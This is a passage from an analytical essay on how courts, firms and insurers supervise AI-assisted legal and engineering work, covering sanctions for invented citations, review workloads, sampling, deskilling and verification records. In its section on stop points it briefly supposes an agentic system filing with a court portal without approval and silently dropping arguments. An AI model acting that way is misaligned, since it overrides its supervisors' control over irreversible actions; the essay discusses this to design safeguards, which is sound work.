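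By August 2025, Feldman knew that a judge and another lawyer were reading his citations closely and that he could face serious penalties. He still did not check them adequately, so liability does not make every lawyer check properly. His case can't show how other lawyers respond, and those who heed a first warning don't become the subject of a 33-page opinion as he did. But his three rounds of AI review suggest that he wanted some assurance that the brief was correct. Like the programmers who reran the example they had been given, he did extra checks that could not establish whether his work was correct, and a larger fine might only have led him to run a fourth AI review.

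The heaviest penalty also fell on Affable, which had relied on its lawyer to know whether the cases were real. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client could sue Feldman for malpractice. To win, Affable would generally have to prove that it would have done better with a competent lawyer. Even if it won, a lawyer who struggles to pay $43,000 in fees might not be able to compensate it for losing the trademark case unless he has insurance.

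The Louisiana lawyer who had Claude correct a brief's false quotations, and filed the result unread, had also been warned, by his own clerk. Besides the $1,000 fine, the judge ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI in legal practice and wrote that ignorance of the risks was no longer an excuse. But the judge granted part of the motion that the brief supported, The Straits Times reports, whereas Affable lost everything. Both outcomes followed from the courts' reasoning, but a client who hires a careless lawyer can't predict which to expect.

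### Supervisors, local counsel and opponents

Courts have begun to penalise lawyers for false citations they did not write. In April 2026 Magistrate Judge Peter Kang fined Lenden Webb, a California lawyer, $1,001 in *Hill v. Workday*, mainly because he had failed to supervise his colleague Katherine Cervantes. She had submitted a brief with an invented citation, and Kang had admonished her in September 2025. Kang ordered Webb to circulate the ruling to every lawyer and paralegal in the firm and to take four hours of training, half of it on supervision. Such a sanction appears to be rare, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026). Kang wrote that supervisors who remain counsel of record fail in their duty if they do not question defective filings, even those they neither drafted nor signed.

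The ruling puts pressure on Webb, who can change how the firm works. Cervantes could check her next brief more carefully, but Webb could require a second lawyer to open every cited case. That lawyer might still miss false citations, as several reviewers did in an Illinois case.

Judges disagree more about local counsel, the lawyers admitted in a particular court who work with lawyers from elsewhere. In a Mississippi dispute, lawyers on both sides had filed briefs with invented cases. In June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock barred the two outside lawyers from the district for two years and fined them $2,500 and $3,500. The two local lawyers had not drafted the filings, but she compared their role to a rubber stamp, fined them $1,000 each and removed them from the case for failing to review what was filed.

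A Delaware magistrate judge was more lenient in November. Keckley (2026) reports that the judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

Local counsel who receive a finished brief just before the deadline have little control over it, so a heavy fine might turn them into a moral crumple zone. But they can refuse to file, and they can tell the outside lawyers at the start of the case that every draft must arrive two days early. The Mississippi ruling gives them a strong reason to do that. If other courts accept a late draft as an excuse, outside lawyers will have less reason to send their drafts early.

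Courts also expect more of opposing counsel. In *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), a lawyer had cited two nonexistent cases and a false quotation in the standard-of-review section of an appeal brief. At the hearing he denied using AI, then admitted in a letter that he had copied the passage from another brief, which he could no longer find. The Seventh Circuit only admonished him, because he had not meant to mislead, had apologised, and had used the cases to support an undisputed legal standard. According to Mondaq (2026), the court also wrote that opposing counsel's failure to notice the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree", but it did not create a formal duty to check an opponent's citations.

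Other courts have denied requests from parties whose lawyers missed the other side's fabrications. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* (2026) reports that the California court in *Noland* refused to award legal fees to the winning side, which had not alerted it to the fabrications. In another California appeal, over the custody of a dog, a man argued that the trial judge had relied on two invented cases from his former partner's lawyer. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but would not help him, because his own lawyer had put the same cases into the order she drafted for the judge.

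Thomas Wilkinson, who serves on the ABA's ethics committee, told the journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate is "somewhat of a slippery slope". Such punishment also makes clients pay for checking the other side's work, unless a court shifts the cost as Failla did. Still, these rulings could improve checking more than larger fines do. Doubling the chance that an opponent finds a false citation raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the fine, and it also gives the court a more reliable brief.

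### Six hundred American cases with a lawyer

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It includes warnings as well as sanctions, but not false citations that no court noticed. The table gives the American cases by year. The first column is Langham's count from July 2026, and the second is Vaquill's count of cases involving a lawyer, from a copy of the data downloaded on 12 October.

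| Year | All American cases | Cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 so far | 668 | 361 |

Cases involving a lawyer rose from about 17 a month in 2025 to about 39 a month in 2026. Demir reports that 1,264 of the 2,203 cases listed worldwide by 19 October came from 2026.

These numbers show that penalties have not solved the problem, but they can't show whether penalties work, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers now prepare with AI. Suppose lawyers filed 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 1 per cent cited invented cases, and courts noticed a tenth of those. The database would gain 10 entries. If lawyers filed 100,000 such briefs the next year, checked them well enough to halve the error rate, and courts noticed a fifth of the bad ones, the database would gain 100 entries, ten times as many, even though lawyers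 were checking better.

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts that better detection explains the rise, since people would then have found many older cases from 2023 and 2024 too. This isn't convincing, because a case enters the database only when a court deals with it, and courts rarely go back to check the citations in closed cases. A judge who has learned to look for invented cases finds them in this year's briefs. But detection would have had to improve enormously to explain a rise from 14 to 207 in a single year, so wider use of AI must account for much of it.

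People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's count, or 59 per cent. They have no licence to lose and often no access to a commercial database, and many do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. An assessment of how professionals respond to penalties should therefore exclude them. The number of lawyers in the count still rises steeply.

Courts also rule long after the conduct. Feldman filed his first brief in June 2025, and Failla's judgment followed in February 2026. Many of the lawyers in the 2026 figures had made their mistakes before the largest penalties became known, so any effect of those penalties would appear in later counts.

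A change in the kind of errors might be a sign that lawyers have responded. The Fifth Circuit observed in *Fletcher* that the problem is now often false quotations and statements attributed to real cases, rather than invented cases, which are easier to recognise. This could be because lawyers have started confirming that cases exist without reading them, or because research tools have stopped inventing cases, and the court's remark doesn't show which.

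### Engineering errors without a public record

Engineering has no equivalent of Charlotin's database, partly because engineering errors are less likely to be found and made public. An opposing lawyer reads a brief within weeks and looks for mistakes, but nobody has the same reason to read every sheet of a drainage plan. A building department may review the drawings, but when it finds a missing overflow, it usually asks for a correction, and the public never hears of it. An unnoticed defect may stay hidden until a heavy storm ten years later, when it could be hard to establish which software the engineer used.

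Even when a defect causes damage, the owner, contractor, engineer and insurers often settle privately, and the settlement may forbid the parties to discuss what happened. By contrast, a judge who finds an invented case in a filing usually writes a public order. Faults like those in NSPE's Case 24-2 might never become public, because a client who spots them can send the plans back.

So a shortage of published cases would not show that engineers check better than lawyers. Gonzales, McDonald and McMullin (2026) write that AI already does substantive work on design and construction projects, often without anyone asking how this affects liability. If they are right, some errors that will lead to claims are probably already in sealed drawings.

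Engineers who testify as expert witnesses work under conditions more like a lawyer's, because an opponent reads their report and can attack it in court. Courts have already penalised experts over AI errors. In November 2025, a court in Darmstadt, Germany, reduced an expert's fee to nothing over fabricated material in a submission, though the database entry does not give the expert's field. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a California case, an expert's statement on which Claude had been used cited a real article under an invented title and authors. According to Charlotin, the judge struck out part of the filing and considered the error when assessing the expert's credibility. Neither entry identifies an engineer, but an engineer whose report cites a nonexistent building-code clause should expect similar treatment.

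### Who pays when an insurer does

Professional liability insurance protects clients, but it also gives engineers and lawyers less to lose from skipping a check. When a client sues for negligence, the insurer usually pays most of the damages, and the professional pays the deductible and perhaps a higher premium later. Policies commonly exclude court fines, however, so a lawyer may pay more out of pocket for a $3,000 sanction than for a much larger negligence claim.

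An insurer can restore some of the incentive to check by asking how a firm reviews AI output before selling it a policy, and by charging careless firms more. It could also exclude AI-assisted work altogether. The firm would then have a strong reason to check, but it might not be able to pay a client harmed by an error. If a small engineering practice designed a retaining wall that failed, the wall's owner could be left with most of the loss.

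Lucas (2026), in *AI won't sink A&E firms. Poor governance will*, argues that the professional seal keeps people accountable for every design decision, and that architecture and engineering firms with good governance can turn a perceived risk into a competitive advantage. This will work only if clients and insurers can tell which firms review well and which only claim to. If they ask on an application form whether an engineer checks all AI output, both kinds of firm will give the same answer. If they ask what share of deliberately planted errors the firm catches, it would be harder for a firm to answer without testing its reviewers.

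### A fairer test of deterrence

Oliver Roberts has proposed that American courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). That would give a more complete count than a database that depends on volunteers and news reports, but it would still include only the errors that courts noticed and punished.

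Researchers would learn more from a random sample of lawyers' briefs, including those that nobody challenged. A program could look up every citation, and a person could confirm the apparent fabrications. The researchers would sample briefs from the months before and after a court imposed its first severe sanction, and from the same months in a similar court that had not imposed one. Lawyers in both courts would be using much the same tools, so a steeper fall in invented cases in the first court would suggest that the penalty had made lawyers check. Some lawyers might respond to the sanction by giving up AI, so the researchers would also need to ask a sample of them, anonymously, whether they had used it.

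If one brief in 200 contains an invented case and a severe sanction halves that rate, researchers would need about 9,400 briefs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Automatic lookups make a sample that large feasible. Reading enough cases to find out whether lawyers also check what their sources mean would take far more work.

In engineering, insurers hold much of the useful information. They could pool anonymous records of settled claims that note whether the firm used AI, what the firm checked and how the defect was discovered. Claims take years to arrive, so building departments could provide an earlier measure by recording the corrections they request before issuing a permit. Researchers could then compare firms whose insurers require evidence of review with similar firms whose insurers do not, to see whether the first group submits plans with fewer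 missing safety features.

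## Can supervision be kept up as volume grows and skills change?

An engineer who carefully checks one AI-generated design shows that such a check is possible, but may not check the thousandth as carefully. That depends on how much time the firm allows, whether it starts checking only a sample of designs, and whether the engineer could still do the work without the tool.

### Seven hours instead of ten

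Suppose a lawyer needs 10 hours to research and write a brief without AI. With an AI tool, drafting takes 1 hour. The brief cites 60 authorities, and the lawyer spends 6 minutes checking each one, enough to find the case and read the relevant passage. Checking takes 6 hours, so the brief takes 7 hours, a saving of 30 per cent.

A faster drafting tool can save little more time, because the brief would still take 6 hours even if the draft appeared instantly. A firm that wants it done in 4 hours has to halve the checking time. It could check each authority faster, cite fewer authorities or, most easily, leave some unchecked.

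The saving is also easily lost, since it disappears if each check takes 9 minutes or the tool cites 90 authorities. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models cite more cases per document than older models do, and that those cases are less familiar. Other decisions had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, but the typical case chosen by GPT-4o as few as 105 times. A less famous case may suit the client better, but the lawyer is less likely to know it already.

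Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that lawyers must verify more as AI makes them more efficient, so its net value to them is often negligible. A practitioner replying in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw (*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, 2025) objects that lawyers have always checked junior colleagues' memos, and that editing a mediocre draft is faster than starting from a blank page. The practitioner also points out that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion data, but offers little in return. The dispute depends largely on how long checking takes.

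*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) provides one rough measurement of how long verification takes. Law students and a paralegal took two to three hours to answer eight questions on Canadian case law, or about 15 to 23 minutes each. Experts later took over an hour per question to judge whether the cases found by AI search systems were relevant. Zhao and colleagues had expected this to be faster, and they call verification a "huge bottleneck".

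The comparison probably exaggerates the problem. The experts judged results from several search systems for each question, whereas a lawyer would normally use one and could stop after finding enough support. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. They cite Choi and colleagues' trial as evidence that AI does not raise productivity, although the students in that trial worked much faster with AI.

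Surveys conflict on how much legal professionals benefit from AI. Global Legal Post's *Majority of legal professionals say AI verification costs outweigh AI benefits* reports that 67 per cent of 850 senior legal professionals thought the burden of checking AI output outweighed the benefits. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that 38 per cent of those who used generative AI said it saved them one to five hours a week, and only 6 per cent saw no productivity benefit. These results could both be true if AI saves junior staff time on drafting but gives senior staff more to check. Both surveys rely on respondents' own estimates, and Morae, the company behind the first, sells legal services.

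### Four minutes for a 55-page file

Reviewers at a Los Angeles court have too little time for the number of cases they handle. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment for the other side, but its staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report that the court's lawyers review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments a year in debt cases. They estimate that the lawyers have about 4 minutes to check each file, which averages 55 pages, against more than a dozen requirements.

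Law students who applied the same requirements for the study took 14.1 minutes per case. They examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 per cent, a major defect should have prevented judgment, and in another 10 per cent the court should have reduced the amount.

At the students' pace, 30,000 cases would take about 7,050 hours a year instead of 2,000. The extra 5,050 hours would require nearly three more full-time lawyers, each working 1,800 hours a year. The court's lawyers have more practice and might need less time than the students, but nobody can read 55 pages closely in 4 minutes. The study does not show that spending more time would have caught every defect.

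Worledge and colleagues also provide the best evidence that checking can get faster without getting worse. They built an AI assistant that assesses each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the file. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 25.9 per cent faster and 6.0 per cent more accurate. A similar gain in speed would cut the 6 hours of checking in the example to about 4.5, with every authority still checked.

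A lawyer checking a brief may gain less. The assistant dealt with seven fixed requirements, and the evidence for each was either in the file or missing. Whether a case supports an argument is often less clear. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) suggests a more modest use of AI, in which a tool separates easy citations from difficult ones so that lawyers can spend their time on the difficult ones.

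### Doubling output at a software company

Software companies keep detailed records of who reviewed what, which makes them useful for studying supervision over time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the developers' output within twelve months using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are merged into the product.

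The developers reached the goal after ten months. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

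The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold but its reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved without comment roughly twice as many as before. For every 100 pull requests before the change, about 11 had no human review. Afterwards, those 100 had grown to 310, of which about 99 had no human review, nine times as many as before.

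He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps human reviewers had caught few serious defects before, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. But reversals reflect only defects that somebody noticed, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company can also repair released software far more easily than an engineer can repair a foundation.

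This was one company with generous AI budgets, and its developers had no professional seal to protect. Engineers and lawyers can't leave a third of the work they seal or sign without any human review, but they can sign a document they haven't read, which is equivalent to approving it without comment.

A law firm that doubled its output without hiring would have the same problem. Suppose it used to spend 3,000 hours a year writing 300 briefs by hand. With AI, drafting 600 briefs takes 600 hours, which leaves 2,400 hours to check 36,000 authorities, or 4 minutes each instead of 6. Spending 6 minutes on each would take 1,200 more hours than the firm has.

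*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking because a mistake costs them more than checking does. This seems too optimistic, given how many lawyers still cite invented cases in their filings. The argument also implies that lawyers will check less when time is short, because an hour of checking then displaces billable work while the penalty for a mistake stays the same.

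### What sixty correct items show

A firm that cannot check everything may check a sample. If it checks 60 randomly chosen items and finds no errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 5 per cent (3/60, by the 3/n rule), but one item in 25 could still be wrong.

Checking a sample may be good enough in document review. Suppose software has set aside 80,000 documents as irrelevant to a lawsuit, and lawyers read 60 of them and find nothing relevant. As many as 4,000 relevant documents could remain in the pile. If that is too many, the lawyers can read 600, and if they still find nothing, the limit falls to about 400. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains that sampling works here because the collection is fixed and its size is known. The judge in *Da Silva Moore* accepted that missing one document is not necessarily a failure.

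Sampling works much less well for the citations in a brief. If one of 60 citations is false and a lawyer checks 20 at random, the chance of missing it is two in three. Even a lawyer who checks 50 will miss it one time in six, and a single invented case can lead to a sanction. Williams makes the stronger claim that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document, because it is one piece of writing and not a sample from a larger set. A firm can still sample citations across all its briefs to estimate how often its checks fail, but a low failure rate doesn't guarantee that the citations in any one brief are correct.

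Checking a sample of citations will not reveal a precedent that the tool left out. Williams writes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. A lawyer might compromise by spending an hour searching independently for the leading cases, which would bring the brief in the example to 8 hours.

Structural engineering has a similar problem. A building's weight and the force of the wind reach the ground along a load path of beams, columns, connections and foundations. If one essential connection is missing, the building may not stand even if sixty others are correct, so an engineer has to follow the whole path.

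Engineers use samples when items are alike. They test a few cylinders of concrete from a batch because the rest came from the same mix. They could sample AI-generated details in the same way if the tool had used one connection 200 times. They would check that connection thoroughly, then confirm that the other 199 were identical and carried no greater load. If the tool had designed each connection separately, they would have to check them all.

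### Checking again after an update

A test result applies to the tool, task and rules at the time of the test. The eight models that Liu and colleagues tested had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so a lawyer who kept using the same website would have moved from one to the next without choosing to. Someone who tested the best GPT-4o version in 2024 and never tested again would have missed the rise in false citations from about 1 per cent with that version to over 6 per cent with GPT-5.1.

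A firm would need to check about 200 citations from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change that large. At 6 minutes per citation, the checks take 20 hours per update if the firm has kept its results for the old version. Automatic lookups would save time on finding invented cases, but not on finding real cases that are misdescribed.

Changes in the law matter even if the tool stays the same. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* traces many of the confident errors it found to the 2018 amendments to India's Specific Relief Act, which governs when courts can order someone to carry out a contract. The study appeared in 2026, eight years after the change, and the models still didn't reflect it reliably. A firm therefore can't assume that a new model will be accurate about recent law.

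Engineers face the same problem when a state adopts a new edition of its building code. A firm could keep a set of solved designs and run them through the tool after every update, as programmers retest old features. The firm would also have to update the answers to match the new code, or a tool that still applied the old one would pass.

Small firms may not have the time or expertise for this. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, studied the state court system's rules and guidance on AI and found that they tell legal aid programmes to track their own error rates. When the courts' technology division approves a tool for staff, it confirms only that the tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. Williams proposes shared benchmarks, along with test programs that each organisation can run on its own private documents. This would save thousands of firms from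 repeating the same work, though each would still need to test the tasks unique to it.

### Skills that fade

Bainbridge's concern that people lose skills they no longer use has some recent support from medicine, where there is a before-and-after comparison that law and engineering lack. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

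This was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less watchful because they were used to the software pointing things out. If so, they might recover quickly with practice, but patients would still be worse off whenever the software was unavailable.

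The result is most relevant to work that professionals do by eye, such as looking for cracks in photographs of a bridge. It is weaker evidence about legal reasoning or structural calculation, where people work more slowly and can consult a source.

### Learning the work when a tool does it

Junior professionals risk never acquiring the skills. A new lawyer learns an area of law partly by searching for cases and discarding most of them. A graduate engineer learns what a sensible beam size looks like by calculating many beams. A graduate could now spend much of the supervised practice required for a licence correcting an AI tool's output.

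Firms need junior staff to become good reviewers. He et al. cite research which found that it was mostly experienced developers who could evaluate and debug AI output, and that access to AI widened the gap between them and less experienced developers. If firms hire fewer juniors because a tool does their work, or train them badly, they will have fewer capable reviewers in ten years.

So far, people have raised concerns about AI's effect on junior professionals' skills more than they have measured it. Over a third of the legal professionals surveyed by Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells software to law firms, reported inadequate training, and the company notes questions about reduced opportunities for junior lawyers. Based on its interviews, the ACEC Research Institute lists changes in how engineers develop judgement among the risks of AI. Neither organisation measured whether today's juniors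 know less than their predecessors did.

There is also evidence that people can learn from AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents who received suggested replies from an AI tool. The least experienced agents gained the most. When the tool went down, agents who had used it still resolved problems faster than they had before it was introduced, so they seem to have learned something from it. But a support agent soon finds out whether a reply solved the customer's problem, while an engineer may wait years to learn that a drain was too small.

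The effect of AI on learning also depends on the tool's design. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 as an aid to mathematics practice with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm but did not raise exam scores.

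Law and engineering firms could have juniors attempt a task before the tool comments on it. Checking citations could also be useful training, since it involves reading many cases. But a junior who only checks citations gets no practice in searching for cases the tool missed. Beginners are also weak reviewers, so an experienced colleague would have to go over at least some of their checks and explain what they overlooked.

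### A year's budget for supervision

Sustained supervision uses up part of the time that AI saves. If lawyers at the firm that writes 300 briefs a year write one brief in ten without AI to keep up their skills, those 30 briefs take 300 hours. The other 270 take 8 hours each, including the search for missing precedents, or 2,160 hours. Testing the tool after four updates a year adds 80 hours. The total is 2,540 hours, compared with 3,000 before AI, so the firm saves about 15 per cent instead of the 30 per cent it might have expected. Time spent training juniors would reduce the saving further.

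The firm also has to spread the checking among enough people. LexBlog lists a manageable volume of decisions as one condition for real human review. No study has established how many hours a day a lawyer can check citations well. If the limit is 3 hours, one lawyer can check 30 authorities a day and would need 540 working days to check the 16,200 authorities in the 270 AI-drafted briefs. At 225 working days a year, the firm would need at least three lawyers to finish within a year.

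A light workload may not be enough to keep people engaged. Faas and colleagues followed university tutors who had to review only five AI conversations a week and still found the work repetitive. Their feedback changed the AI assistant only once during the study. Reviewers in a firm might stay more alert if they alternated between checking and doing their own drafting, and if the firm corrected the tool or its instructions whenever they reported a recurring error.

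An engineering firm can build a similar budget, but it would need its own figures for how long it takes to check a drainage plan or a steel frame properly. A manager could then base the fee and the deadline on those hours. If the client will not pay for them, the firm can take on less work or do more of it without the tool.

### Following reviewers for four years

Researchers could measure how volume affects review from records that many firms already have. Legal databases log which cases a user opens and for how long, and engineering software can record which parts of a model someone inspected. With users' consent, researchers could track the minutes spent reviewing each authority or drawing as a firm's output grew, and have independent experts recheck a random sample of finished work. If review time fell and errors in the sample did not rise, reviewers would have become more efficient,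 but if errors rose, the firm would have been saving time by checking less.

The dispute about skill requires a longer study. Firms could randomly assign new lawyers and engineers either to use AI whenever they liked or to do a third of their work without it. Every year, both groups would take the same tests without AI, in which lawyers would draft a short argument, engineers would size a simple frame, and everyone would look for errors and omissions in someone else's work. Four years would cover the usual period of supervised practice for an engineering licence. If the two groups did equally well at the end, firms could stop reserving work for juniors to do without AI. If the group with unrestricted AI use had fallen behind, licensing boards would have good reason to require a minimum amount of unaided work before licensing an engineer.

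## Can redesigned roles keep accountability clear?

Even a firm with skilled reviewers and enough hours can miss an error if nobody has the job of finding it. This seems to have happened in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, an Illinois case. In December 2025, a court ordered a law firm in the case to pay $50,000 and one lawyer to pay $10,000.

### Fifty-eight cases that nobody had to open

Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes how false citations got into the firm's post-trial brief. A partner with eleven years' experience had written part of it with ChatGPT. She told the court she knew AI tools could hallucinate but had not understood that they could invent case law. She also knew that other partners, including lead counsel, would review her work, and they did. Lead counsel said he did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. He argued that only one of the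 brief's 58 cited cases was false, but the other side then found fourteen citations that did not support what the brief claimed.

Several of the firm's roughly 440 lawyers, including the drafter, had published articles about the dangers of unverified AI output, so ignorance is a poor explanation for what happened. Another court had also sanctioned the drafter over a filing with at least 12 invalid citations. The firm had once required its leaders and IT department to approve any use of AI in a brief, but by the time of the filing it only required lawyers who used AI to "meticulously review" the output themselves. The drafter was therefore the only person assigned to check the output, and she was counting on her colleagues to do it.

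These accounts come from lawyers who faced sanctions and had reason to play down their own part. The court's main objection was that they understated the number of false citations after the other side raised the problem. Clearer roles would not have made them more candid, but a record of who had opened which case would have made the number harder to understate.

A clear role would have started with a defined task, such as opening each cited case and comparing it with the sentence that cites it. The person doing it would need the authority to hold the brief back, even if a senior partner wanted to file it, and enough legal knowledge to recognise a misdescribed case. They would also need almost six hours, at six minutes a case. They would have to record the checks they made, so that the lawyer who signed the brief could see what remained unchecked.

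### A named verifier and a record

The simplest redesign is to assign each check to one person and have them record what they did. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a guide for architects, shows why this is needed with an imagined code study, a document that explains how a building meets the building code. A language model combines the base code with another jurisdiction's amendment and cites a fire-resistance provision that does not exist in the edition the local authority adopted. The office is close to a deadline, and nobody is assigned to check the citation against the code. The architect seals the documents after reading only the study's conclusion. Months later, a plans examiner or a contractor finds the mistake.

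Under the guide, a verification record also describes the test the verifier used. For the code study, the entry would name the person who looked for the provision in the adopted edition and note that it was not there. This is much more useful than a tick beside "AI output reviewed". The programmers who missed silent defects could often have ticked that box truthfully, but a description of their tests would have shown that many had tested the wrong thing.

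The guide bases the amount of review on how hard the output is to check and how much harm an error could do. It offers no safe harbour, so an architect who follows it may still have breached the standard of care. A missing record does not prove that nobody checked, but it leaves the firm to reconstruct its decisions from memory, perhaps years later and under questioning by an opponent's lawyer.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) has stricter guidelines on AI. Engineers may give an AI tool only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete. They must keep records of the inputs, the processing methods, their assessments of the tool and how they validated the results. They must also be able to reproduce the output without AI.

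This last requirement is easy to apply to a retaining wall, which an engineer can calculate by hand, but harder to apply to a tool that compares 5,000 layouts and recommends one. The engineer could confirm that the recommended layout is safe but could not repeat the search, and the guidelines do not specify whether that is enough. They also require engineers to be able to reproduce the work, but not to do so each time. An engineer who has not sized a beam by hand for five years may wrongly believe they still can.

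After the English High Court warned about false citations in *Ayinde*, the law firm CMS similarly advised firms to require documented human review and sign-off for every court document prepared with AI.

A verifier can fill in a record without thinking, as Bainbridge's plant operators could with their logs. Firms also have a reason to record less than they should, because an opponent may obtain the record in a lawsuit. An entry showing that someone spent forty minutes on sixty authorities would help a client suing the firm. Leaving the times out protects the firm, but the firm also loses the best evidence that its verifier had too little time.

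### A checker from another organisation

A verifier inside the firm has the same deadline and often the same boss as the person who drafted the work. British highway authorities avoid this for their most complex bridges by requiring a check from a separate organisation. The practice grew out of the collapse of two steel box-girder bridges during construction in 1970, at Milford Haven in Wales and in Melbourne. A committee led by the physicist Alec Merrison recommended independent checks of such designs.

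Today the designer and the highway authority first agree on the basis of the design, including the loads and methods of analysis, in a document called an approval in principle. The designer then works out the details. Another engineer in the same firm can check the design of the simplest structures, but for the most complex ones an outside checker does its own calculations, and the checker and the designer sign separate certificates.

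This arrangement suits AI-assisted engineering in two ways. The agreement at the start makes people settle the concept before a tool generates any details, as responsible charge seems to require. And a checker who recalculates the structure doesn't have to read the designer's draft, so a persuasive explanation from the tool cannot mislead them. The advantage shrinks if both organisations use the same AI model, or different models that tend to make the same mistakes. A highway authority could prevent this by requiring the checker to use a conventional solver.

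The outside check costs a second set of fees and takes time, so it would be excessive for a garden wall. It can also fail if the agreed basis is wrong. If both organisations accept a groundwater level that is two metres too low, their calculations will match, but the foundation may still be unsafe. Two certificates can also leave something that neither covers, as happened with the precast structure in Minnesota.

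Opposing lawyers already act as outside checkers, but they see a brief only after it is filed. A firm could hire another firm to check the draft before then, under an agreement that protects the client's confidences. For a lawyer who practises alone, such as Steven Feldman in *Flycatcher*, this may be the only way to have someone else check the brief. Outside review would make most sense for filings where a mistake could end the case.

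### Stop points for an agentic system

Checking the finished document is less useful when an agentic system has made many decisions while producing it. Meyers and Adler argue that a lawyer now supervises "a system of delegated decisions" rather than an answer. A system drafting a motion may choose which facts matter, calculate the deadline and drop a weak argument, and the lawyer who reads the motion may find no trace of that argument. Meyers and Adler also point out that the system has no licence to lose and no judgement to train, so a supervisor cannot influence it in the ways that work on a junior colleague.

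A supervisor can instead decide in advance where the system must stop until a named person approves the next step. These stops are most useful before actions that are hard to undo, such as filing a motion or ordering steel, and after decisions that affect a lot of later work. For example, if the system counts a deadline from the wrong date, it may schedule every later task too late. In engineering, a person should confirm the soil strength before the system sizes the foundation, because a wrong value would affect every dimension that follows.

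The approval requirement has to be enforced technically as well as written into a policy. A system that has the password to the court's filing portal can file without approval, even if it has been instructed not to. Giving the password only to the supervising lawyer prevents this.

However, stop points take up the supervisor's time. Suppose a lawyer supervises 40 matters and each reaches 10 stop points a week. At 5 minutes per approval, the lawyer spends more than 33 hours approving steps. With 3 stop points per matter, the approvals take 10 hours, but the system makes the other seven decisions on each matter alone. The supervisor therefore needs the authority to take on fewer matters as well as to stop any one of them.

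### What *Mazur* allows a solicitor to delegate

English courts have recently had to decide how closely a lawyer must supervise other people's work. Peter Middleton, who issued the claim in *Mazur*, was his firm's head of commercial litigation but had no practising certificate. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the firm replaced him with a solicitor after the defendants objected, and reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. The regulator did not investigate further because it believed the firm's authorisation covered him. The High Court disagreed and held that staff like him could only support a solicitor who was conducting the litigation.

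The appeal in *CILEX and others v Mazur and others* (2026) depended on the meaning of "carry on" in the Legal Services Act 2007, which allows only certain people to carry on the conduct of litigation. In the Court of Appeal, Sir Colin Birss read "conduct of litigation" as the tasks, such as issuing a claim, and "carry on" as directing and controlling those tasks and being responsible for them. When a clerk issues a claim for a solicitor, it is therefore the solicitor who carries on the litigation.

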